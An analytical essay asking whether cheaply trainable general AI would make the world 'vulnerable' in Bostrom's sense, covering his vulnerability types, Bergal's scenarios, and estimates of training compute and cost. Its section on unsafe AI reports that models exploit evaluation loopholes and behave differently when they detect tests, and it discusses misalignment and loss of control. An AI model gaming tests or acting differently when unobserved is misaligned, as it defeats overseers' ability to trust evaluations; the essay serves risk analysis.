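# Cheaply Trainable General AI and the Vulnerable World Hypothesis

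## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the case of cheap general AI

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if people keep inventing, they will at some point reach a technology that almost certainly devastates civilization, unless policing and international government have by then become far stronger than they are now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and first defined it carefully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bertrand Russell arguably voiced a version of it in 1945, in a speech to the House of Lords about Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the future of humanity.

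One candidate for such a technology is general AI that anyone could build. General AI here means a system that can learn and carry out nearly any intellectual task a capable human can, including research and long plans. "Anyone" means a private person or a small group with modest hardware, from one gaming graphics card to about a hundred, bought or rented. Nobody has shown that building general AI this cheaply is possible, so what follows asks whether the world would be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense if it were.

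### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or invention, and it cannot be put back once drawn. The balls so far have been mostly white, meaning beneficial, with some gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Their overall effect has been very good. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold over ten thousand years, and in the last two centuries incomes and life expectancy have risen too. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because he does not think anyone's technology policy has been particularly wise.

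Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass, put together in the right way, had been enough to make one.

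Nuclear weapons could have turned out to be easy to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that a one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, which would cost around $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, so energy was never the expensive part. The difficulty of making fissile material keeps nuclear weapons out of private hands, and before 1933 nobody could have known that this difficulty would exist.

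In Bostrom's altered history, Szilard first tries secrecy. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he explains the danger, but explaining it spreads the dangerous idea. Suppose he then persuades the American government, with Einstein's help, to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Physicists who have lost their field speculate about the reason, and some guess correctly. Someone who opposes the ban publishes the secret on principle. Employees accidentally reveal secrets, spies carry them abroad, and scientists in other countries discover the same idea independently.

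If each of *n* people independently has probability *p* of revealing a secret, the probability that nobody reveals it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 500 physicists and a 1 percent chance for each, that probability is less than 1 percent, so the secret will almost certainly get out even though nearly all of the physicists would keep it.

Confiscating the materials would work no better. A government could ban glass, but shards would remain scattered over the landscape for a long time. It could seize batteries, but people would hide some. Metal is too basic to civilization to remove. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people who merely want to see what happens would destroy many cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities, do without electricity and glass, and live under informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version,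 the state collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb from the ruins. Even then, the survivors remember how to make one, or their descendants rediscover it once they take up physics again.

The story assumes that competent people would rediscover the idea independently and that the ingredients are already everywhere. If either assumption were false, the world would have something it could control, as the real world did with plutonium and uranium. In AI, the idea corresponds to training methods and the ingredients to graphics cards, which are common but have to be manufactured and bought.

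### What exactly the hypothesis claims

The precise version of Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features, and he thinks the present world has all of them.

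- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly rejects.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
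- Motives are diverse. Many people and governments act largely on self-interest, and there are also some who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, a group that Bostrom names the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom uses "anarchy" more broadly than scholars of international relations, who use it to mean the lack of an authority above states. He also means that states have incomplete control over the people within them. Even well-run states that try hard to prevent murder do not prevent all of it. Societies survive this because one murderer can do only so much harm, but a technology that let one person do far more would make the same gap in policing intolerable.

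Bostrom also defines "devastation" precisely, as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is roughly 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less, and most of that came back within a few years. This threshold is therefore far above any disaster of the last century but well short of human extinction. Bostrom chose it because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to very intrusive remedies, and he thinks something less than extinction would be enough.

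"Extremely likely" is looser, since Bostrom attaches no figure to it and his definition contains no time limit. The missing time limit matters because a steady risk accumulates, so whether it counts as a vulnerability depends on how long it lasts. For example, a 2 percent chance of devastation per year adds up to about 18 percent over a decade and about 87 percent over a century.

A vulnerability can be temporary. In the story of the easy bomb, it begins when someone finds the trick and ends if people develop an affordable protection against nuclear explosions or lose the ability to make the bombs. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. According to Bostrom, it can still survive through *stabilization*, which means changing the default condition enough that the vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe. He therefore denies that the hypothesis implies doom.

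Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true. He calls this "an open question", and says only that he would find it unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen approves of leaving the question open. He offers as a rough converse the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. He regards the two as ends of a continuum with plenty of room in between. He also warns against hasty dismissal. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval explosives well, said the atomic bomb would never go off. The example suggests that "this sounds absurd" is poor evidence when the relevant science is still missing, though it does not make any particular black ball more probable.

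The hypothesis is that the urn contains *at least one* black ball, so it is true if general AI that anyone can train is attainable and would devastate an unreformed world. If such AI turns out to be harmless or impossible, the hypothesis remains as open as before, because the black ball could be a pathogen or something nobody has thought of.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways in which a technology could bring about devastation into four types.

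- Type-1, "easy nukes": some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The trouble comes from destructive power reaching a great many people, a few of whom want to use it.
- Type-2a, "safe first strike": powerful actors, typically states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which whoever fired first could have eliminated the other side's nuclear weapons, so that mutual fear would have pushed both toward attack.
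- Type-2b, "worse global warming": a great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation. The example is a climate so sensitive to greenhouse gases that ordinary economic activity would have warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius.
- Type-0, "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden risk, and the default result of discovering it is devastation by accident. The example is a physics experiment that starts turning ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and goes on until it has consumed the planet.

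The main difference between the types is whose motives cause the damage. In both kinds of Type-2 vulnerability, normal people and governments cause it by responding to their incentives. Type-1 requires people with very unusual wishes, and it is dangerous only because a large enough group of people with the means to cause destruction will include some who want to. Those people do not have to cooperate. If hundreds of individuals each ruin a city with a bomb for their own reasons, the combined damage is civilizational in scale.

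Bostrom adds the strict condition that, in a Type-0 case, the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been perfectly coordinated, because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the harms. Someone who knows about the risk but takes it for fear that a rival will get there first belongs under Type-2a. This distinction will matter for people who build AI carelessly, since they may have either misjudged the risk or knowingly accepted it.

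Whether a technology is a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how much harm it can do. Bostrom compares three imaginary technologies. If anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable. If a bomb of a few kilotons took five semi-skilled people a year to make, the world might not be vulnerable. Terrorism would become a good deal worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, the work would be no easier than in the second case, but Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years, because one success anywhere is enough. A technology can therefore qualify by being extremely easy to use and moderately harmful, or moderately easy to use and extremely harmful.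 To judge whether general AI qualifies, one has to know how much damage a single builder could do as well as how little training costs.

### Judging a ball before drawing it

The simple version of the urn is an odd fit for AI, because the color of each ball is a complete surprise and nobody could usefully discuss a technology that does not exist yet. Bostrom concedes this and amends the picture by giving the balls textures that correlate with their colors, so that someone reaching into the urn gets clues. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, takes the idea further and proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. No such map exists for AI, only a short sketch of one region of it.

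*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Asya Bergal, AI Impacts, 2020) describes a class of scenarios in which a very large number of people can build dangerous, unsafe general AI before anyone can build safe general AI. Bergal uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for what this report calls general AI. To understand these scenarios, we need to know what it takes to build an AI system and what makes one unsafe.

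Modern AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between these units are called weights. During training, a program feeds the network a very large quantity of data and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network makes mistakes, until it performs well. Running the model means using the trained weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Developers need computing power for both training and running a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

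Training, however, requires a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), while running the model requires a rate of operations per second (FLOP/s). Someone with a slow computer can in principle complete a big training run by waiting long enough. But waiting doesn't help if running the model takes many more operations per second than the computer can deliver, because the model will respond too slowly to be of much use.

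The distinction also determines who can prevent access. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody can recall such a model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring. But the developer could have chosen not to publish the weights. If training were cheap, withholding them would protect nobody, because a person who wanted an AI system without safeguards could train one.

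Bergal does not define "unsafe," which can cover two different cases. An AI system might do what its builder wants when the builder wants something terrible. Or it might be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its builder did not intend. Misalignment can arise because builders do not write goals into a neural network directly. They choose data and a way of scoring performance, and training produces weights that score well. Those weights may correspond to the intended goal or to another goal that happened to earn the same score in the situations that came up in training. Builders have trouble telling which, because the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes. The report also says that models have more often found loopholes in evaluations and told tests apart from real use, so a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently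 outside them.

Slightly wrong goals make a chatbot a nuisance, but in a system that can do research and carry out long plans, they could lead to what the *International AI Safety Report* calls loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain control.

### Bergal's conditions

Bergal thinks her scenario is particularly likely if four conditions hold. The first is that safe general AI is considerably harder to build than unsafe general AI. The second is that AI progress is limited by software rather than computing power, so existing machines are enough once someone finds the right methods. The third is that the computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe general AI is a more direct extension of known techniques than safe general AI is. The fourth is that organizations cannot keep software secret for long, whether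 because their information security is bad or because outsiders will go as far as extorting researchers to get it.

The conditions about software and personal computing power put general AI within reach of many people, and the one about secrecy shortens the time before they get there. These conditions would make the result unsafe only if safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones. If making a system safe took little extra effort, a careless hobbyist would probably end up with a safe one, and the only worry would be malicious builders.

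She also describes a related scenario that may be more troubling. Someone builds safe general AI first, but it is not "defensively advantaged enough" to protect against the unsafe systems that other people build soon afterward. Solving the technical problem of alignment would not help much in that world, because the danger would come from people who did not adopt the solution.

She relies openly on intuition, extrapolating from what she saw in March 2020. Large organizations were making most of the advances, with smaller teams soon reproducing impressive results using far fewer resources. She doubted that the large organizations could protect their software against determined, well-funded thieves. She also saw strong norms of openness among researchers, and commercial reasons for those norms to persist, since secrecy makes it harder to recruit talent.

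Some of that picture is now out of date. The *International AI Safety Report* says that acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so computing power does seem to be an obstacle. It also says that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, so openness is less of a default than Bergal assumed. But her argument was mainly about the people who follow the leaders. The cost of being first is a poor guide to what someone will pay to copy the same ability several years later, with better methods and cheaper chips. It also doesn't show how little computing power general AI would need if someone knew the most efficient way to train it.

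Bergal was unsure whether she had found a distinct class of scenarios. She thought people worried more about an arms race among a few powerful actors. Bostrom's typology gives some reason to think the class is distinct, because it separates rivalry among a few powerful actors from the spread of a dangerous ability to many. A treaty among the powerful actors would do little about that spread unless it also led states to police their own citizens.

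Two differences make cheap general AI less worrying than the easy bomb. Advanced chips have manufacturers and buyers who could be regulated, whereas glass and batteries are in every house. General AI in responsible hands might also protect people against general AI in irresponsible hands, while a bomb cannot protect a city from other bombs. A third difference makes AI more worrying, because a misaligned system could do great harm even if its builder intended none, whereas a bomb does nothing until a person decides to set it off.

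The analogy therefore can't settle the matter, and we have to take the questions in turn. The first is how cheap training could become, because if only governments and large firms can ever afford it, there won't be many builders to fear. The second is how much harm one builder could do with the result, and the third is how many would try. The fourth is what kind of vulnerability this would be, which depends on whether the damage comes from malice, carelessness or competition. The fifth is who could stop it, with what warning and by what means. The last is what we would have to give up to stop it. Bostrom and van der Merwe ask general readers how far we would go in *How vulnerable is the world?*, and their question applies directly here.

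## How much hardware training a general AI would need

Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a general AI, so estimates are indirect. Some researchers start from the human brain, because the amount of computation it does is enough for general intelligence. Others start from large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind today's chatbots, and look at how fast the cost of training them is falling. Estimates based on the brain are lower, and the case for general AI on a home computer relies mostly on them.

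### What it would take to run one

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, gave a 75 percent probability that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, is enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. He gave 85 percent for a gaming PC on sale in 2033 running one at no less than a fifth of human speed. By "human-level" he means able to do innovative science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He also assumes that researchers have had about three years to make the method efficient after learning how to build such a system. Both probabilities are for running a finished system, not for training one on a gaming PC.

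Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on what a machine would need. Brain cells, or neurons, send electrical pulses called spikes to each other across junctions called synapses. One can estimate the brain's computation by multiplying the number of spikes that cross synapses each second by the number of arithmetic operations needed to reproduce the effect of each. Byrnes starts from a report on the brain's computing power by Joe Carlsmith, who estimates that the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, that each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and that reproducing each one takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, gives a range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

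Byrnes argues for the bottom of that range. He thinks 10<sup>15</sup> synapses is too many, partly because that figure assumes every neuron has as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He also thinks one operation per spike is plenty, because on one account of what pyramidal cells compute, their synapses do little more than simple logic. His assumptions give 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and an RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

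He believes even this is generous. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. He argues that simulating neurons is like simulating the calculator, and that a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write the same method directly for the chip. He guesses that this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 100, though he admits he offers no justification for the number.

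The median forecast from 108 people on Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s five years after it was first demonstrated, about 3,000 times Byrnes's limit. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters were imagining larger versions of today's methods. He also notes that the question requires less ability than von Neumann had, so a huge language model might meet its standard through sheer computing power.

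### Memory, bandwidth and sparse activity

A computer also has to hold the model's knowledge in memory and read it fast enough to think with. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes. He guessed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would compress to 100 gigabytes and contains about 100 times as much knowledge as a person does on the subjects they share, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. A person's knowledge of those subjects would then take up 1 gigabyte. About a tenth of the cortex deals with them, so the whole cortex would store 10 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

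In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which alone might take 3 gigabytes or substantially more. Byrnes therefore weakened his claim to say that a brain stores less than about 100 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a system that needed close to 100 would also have to use the PC's slower main memory. This might still work if, as Byrnes thinks, a person uses only a small part of what they know in any one thought.

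He also conceded that he had not carefully distinguished useful knowledge from storage capacity. A learner needs far more capacity than its final knowledge takes up, because it has to track many hypotheses, most of which turn out to be false. Neither correction changed his 75 percent estimate. But the need for spare capacity is a bigger problem for training a model than for running it, since a finished model can discard most of the failed hypotheses.

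Graphics cards are also poorly suited to brain-like activity. They reach top speed only when multiplying large, full tables of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse and most of its neurons are silent at any moment. One critic calculates that a card would have to fill in the missing connections with zeros and update all of them 100 times a second, which raises the requirement from 10<sup>14</sup> to about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Memory speed is another limit. If each of the original 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second requires fetching one byte, it would take about 100 RTX 4090s, which can each read 10<sup>12</sup> bytes a second, just to run a brain-sized model.

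A computer engineer who works on chips for running AI models gets a still larger estimate. He assumes 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, whose strengths would take up 68 terabytes at one byte per connection. Seventeen of Nvidia's H100 data-center cards could do the arithmetic, but storing the connection strengths would take about 960 data-center cards. He puts the total cost at perhaps $50 million.

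Byrnes replies that these critics are copying the brain's wiring when only its method matters. Where the brain represents something by activating a scattered set of neurons, a program could use a serial number. Existing AI models handle language, speech, images and movement with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 terabytes. He also compares GPT-3 with the language areas of the cortex. Running GPT-3 forward and backward once takes about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, while a tenth of the cortex working for 0.3 seconds, roughly the length of a thought, takes about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup>. GPT-3 therefore uses about a tenth as much computation, which would be strange if the brain had so many synapses to save computation.

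That comparison is loose, because GPT-3 produces only a word or part of a word at each step, and it isn't clear how many words correspond to a thought. Still, the critics have mostly shown that an RTX 4090 can't simulate a brain, which Byrnes never claimed. His argument requires an algorithm that does the brain's job in a form that suits the card, and nobody has one. He acknowledges this when he ranks the ways he could be wrong. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that lets the brain work with little computation and will make up for it with brute force.

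### From running to training

Forecasters often use the "lifetime anchor" to get from a rate of computation to a total. They guess that training a general AI would take about as much computation as a human brain performs while it grows up and learns.

At Byrnes's limit of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, 30 years of life (about 9.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds) comes to roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. One RTX 4090 running at full speed would take about 36 years to perform this computation, and a hundred would take a little over four months if the work splits perfectly.

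Renting the hardware for a training run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would cost about $200,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) cites a training run that cost $73 for three hours on a machine with eight H100s, or about $3 per card per hour. An H100 can do around 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second, so at full speed the run would take about 28,000 card-hours and cost roughly $80,000. Real training runs never keep the chips fully busy, and running at 40 percent of top speed raises the cost to about $200,000. That is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a small company, a university group or a well-funded sect.

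Splitting the training across many cards would also lose some time, because the cards have to exchange results throughout. A hundred gaming cards spread over a city would lose more time than a hundred in one room, because the connections between houses are slow. Jack Clark reported in his newsletter *Import AI* in 2024 that the startup Nous Research had a method, DisTrO, for training large networks over consumer internet connections with mixed hardware. He thought it could be either "a nothingburger" or a big deal.

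In 2023, Byrnes did not give a probability for how much hardware training would need. He observed that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation that the engineer uses in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolating from language models, had suggested that the same ratio might be several hundred million for AI. Byrnes had no good explanation for the difference. He concluded that if the ratio is about 20 and a gaming PC can run a general AI, people could also train one on "abundant and untraceable hardware".

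One explanation for the gap, which Byrnes attributes to Carl Shulman among others, is that a brain with so much capacity would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans would have died of other causes long before then. Byrnes doubts that this explains most of the gap. Even if it does, it implies only that longer training would help. A machine might still reach human level without it, since people become engineers in 20 years.

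In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he goes further, guessing that even training a human-level AI from scratch, and not only running it, will take something like one consumer graphics card. He expects it to take 1,000 times less computation than developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, trained around then, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so his estimate implies about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. That would keep an RTX 4090 busy for more than seven years, yet he writes that training on a single card might take "many months". That would require a smaller total, and the most obvious way to get one is to apply the factor of 100 that he never justified, which would cut the 36 years on one card to about four months. So the claim about one card depends on the least supported number in his argument. In practice he expects researchers to use ten H100s or so, which would be far faster and still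 cheap.

Others think learning takes much more hardware than this. One critic accepts 10<sup>14</sup> synapses but allows 1,000 operations per synapse per second where Byrnes allows one, because learning seems to involve complicated processes inside each cell. He says his figure would be a lot lower for running the AI without learning. If he is right, training would take about 360 years on a hundred cards, or one year on about 36,000. Jacob Cannell argues that training needs about 1,000 cards, because of memory rather than arithmetic. His criticism persuaded Byrnes to lower his headline probabilities a little.

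The lifetime anchor also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's learning method. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, one participant asks why training compute shouldn't lie somewhere between a lifetime's worth and evolution's worth. Another agrees that both deserve some weight, but gives evolution less because it is such an inefficient search. Byrnes thinks evolution did only a modest amount of tuning, perhaps no more than a small team of programmers could do by trial and error. If he is wrong, the research before the final training run would need the extra compute.

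### Why nobody has found it yet

With so much money at stake, one might expect somebody to have found a far cheaper method already if it existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough that could have come years earlier, but he lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He adds that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, despite a $1 million prize.

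His main reply is that the cortex uses a learning method that works but that nobody understands. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and with that one design people have invented farming, computers and rockets. He infers that researchers still have something important to discover. I think this is good evidence that another method exists, but weaker evidence that it would run efficiently on computer chips or that anyone will find it soon, since researchers have studied the cortex for decades without working out how it learns.

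Some critics doubt that today's AI designs are missing much. Several rival designs now match the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, without clearly beating it. This could be because most of the gains came from scale, or because all these designs share a limitation that the brain doesn't have.

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes, argues that before anyone has the complete method, people will have weaker, less efficient versions that first become useful on very large clusters of machines. He expects someone to automate big parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Cutting the computation needed from 1,000 human lifetimes' worth to one would take time. Another participant adds that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain's method probably consists of many parts that are each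 useful alone. Someone else replies that inventors developed the steam engine through cruder engines that worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes replies that early versions will attract little notice, because language models will already be able to do the same things. Once the new method does something impressive, he thinks it will take 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. If Greenblatt is right, the main difference is that expensive general AI would come before cheap general AI, giving large developers a head start.

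### How fast language models are getting cheaper

Byrnes looks for a new method because he expects language models will never become general AI. Many researchers disagree. If they are right, we can ignore the brain and ask how soon a small group could afford a training run that only large developers can afford now.

Training gets cheaper even when chips don't improve, because researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computation. The research organization Epoch AI tracks these gains in *AI software progress*, which include better algorithms, data and training techniques. The gains are usually called algorithmic progress, a name Epoch AI considers a bit of a misnomer in *The least understood driver of AI progress* because they also come from better data.

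If training efficiency improves by a factor of *r* every year, a run that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C* / *r*<sup>*t*</sup> FLOP after *t* years, and only *B* FLOP after log(*C*/*B*) / log(*r*) years. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A hundred RTX 4090s running at full speed for a year would perform 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. With these figures as *C* and *B*, *C*/*B* is about 1,900.

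Estimates of *r* vary widely. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of ability had been falling about threefold each year. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is about sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the results.

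| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Years until 100 cards can do it in a year | Years until one card can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 6.9 | 11.1 |
| 6× | Epoch AI, December 2025 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted mean | 1.8 | 3.0 |

If we count from Grok 4's release, a small group could match it on a hundred cards by the spring of 2027 at the fastest rate and in 2032 at the slowest. Cheaper chips would bring both dates forward. If chips also gave 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, the slowest estimate would fall from 6.9 years to about five and a half for the same money.

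The rates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Ho and colleagues used models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages, in which developers have made large gains. It also measured catch-up progress, meaning how little training compute someone needs to reach a level that others have already reached, which is the right measure for small builders who follow large ones. For each level of ability on a benchmark index, MIRI fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for low training compute.

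But the higher rates probably overstate what a small builder would gain. Later models are more likely to have seen the test questions in training, and developers are more likely to have tuned them to do well on tests. Many also use more compute when they answer, which isn't counted as training compute. Small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, so part of their ability depends on compute used to train the larger models. MIRI expects a rate of about 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. If a rate in that range continued, it would take between a year and a half and eleven years before a hundred cards could train a model as capable as Grok 4.

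These dates apply only to copying a 2025 language model, because Grok 4 can't carry out long research projects and so is not a general AI. If a general AI needed ten times as much computation, that would add about two years at the 3× rate and seven months at the 60× rate. But it might need far more. In 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu extrapolated from how language models improve with scale and put a soft ceiling of about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP on the computation needed to match human scientific reasoning. If it did need that much, a hundred cards could train one after 24 years at the 3× rate or six and a half years at the 60× rate.

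### Whether the rates will last

Much of past progress may be unavailable to a small group. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience, without detailed evidence, that better data explains a large fraction of what people credit to algorithms. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on material written by human experts. A small group with a hundred cards and a good algorithm wouldn't have that material unless somebody published or leaked it. Byrnes expects that a brain-like method wouldn't depend on such data. If he is right, this obstacle applies only to language models.

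Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. The Transformer replaced an older design, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows with the size of the model. Byrnes imagines that developers had made only that switch and then built bigger models. The advantage over the LSTM would have grown each year, and a statistician would have recorded steady algorithmic progress although nobody was improving the algorithms. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the innovations it tested give small gains that do not depend on scale. Together, these gains are less than tenfold and make up less than a tenth of the total improvement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence that past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to future ones.

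Byrnes, drawing on the MIT work, estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Other savings come from fitting the software to the hardware, and these are limited because nobody can use more than 100 percent of a chip. If only the 30 percent annual improvement continued, it would take about 29 years before Grok 4 could be trained on a hundred cards.

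The $73 training run is a check on all this. It produced Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, so the price fell 600-fold in seven years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, optimization for 2.5 and better data for 8. Without the hardware factor, the improvement is about 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than any rate in the table, and at that rate Grok 4 needs between 11 and 12 years. One small model can't settle the matter, especially if the gains are larger at larger scale. But this rate comes from an actual training run that a hobbyist could afford, and it makes me doubt that a small group could count on anything like 60-fold.

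### What the final run leaves out

All these figures are for one successful run by someone who already knows what to do. Finding out what to do can take much more. Until 2022, for instance, developers trained large language models with a poor balance between model size and the amount of data. Byrnes suggests that this mistake lasted so long partly because finding it required many very large training runs. The search for the brain's method has already cost billions of dollars and has not yet succeeded.

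Once somebody publishes the method, later developers would not have to find it themselves, but their own failed attempts would still take up hardware time. If each attempt takes four months on a hundred cards, five attempts take 20 months.

Many people would never need to train a model. Byrnes expects the weights of any general AI to end up on the dark web sooner or later, and adjusting a finished model takes far less computation than training one. Anyone who had the weights would need only enough hardware to run them, which is the hardware his 75 percent figure refers to. He therefore doubts that the ratio of training compute to running compute matters much for governance. I think it matters more than he does, because guarding the weights can keep other people from having general AI only if training their own is expensive.

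The evidence does not settle on a single figure, so three cases are worth carrying forward:

- One card. A private person trains a general AI on a gaming PC within months. This needs a brain-like method that is much cheaper than the brain's own computation, and the evidence for it is the weakest. There would be a vast number of possible builders, since buyers had taken around 130,000 RTX 4090s by January 2023, apparently mostly for gaming at home.
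- A hundred cards. A small group trains one in months or a year, for perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. Either Byrnes's 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s is about right for learning as well as thinking, or language models become general AI and their training keeps getting cheaper for long enough. He expects tens of thousands of actors to be able to train such a system once the method is known.
- A data center. Training takes thousands of cards or more, as it would if the critics are right about memory and learning, or if today's methods are the only ones that work. Only governments and large firms can train a general AI, legal limits on training compute have something to catch, and everyone else has to download, rent or steal one.

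## Whether malicious users alone would devastate civilization

If anyone could train a general AI, the people who want to kill on a huge scale could train one too. The technology would meet Bostrom's Type-1 test if those people alone made devastation extremely likely in a world with limited policing. To isolate the effect of malice, we assume for now that every AI system does what its builder wants and that defenses are no better than today's.

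### Ease against destructiveness

Bostrom imagines three weapons. He thinks that a hydrogen bomb anyone could make at a kitchen sink ("very easy nukes") and a pathogen that five people could make in a year ("moderately easy bio-doom") would clearly make the world vulnerable, but that a small bomb requiring the same effort as the pathogen ("moderately easy nukes") "might not quite" do so. He gives no calculation, but a rough one shows why.

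Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no threat of punishment would deter them. One in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people is 8,200. With very easy nukes, a few hundred of them could devastate civilization by destroying one city each. Bostrom adds that after the first attack everyone would know it could be done, which would give the idea to people who had never considered it.

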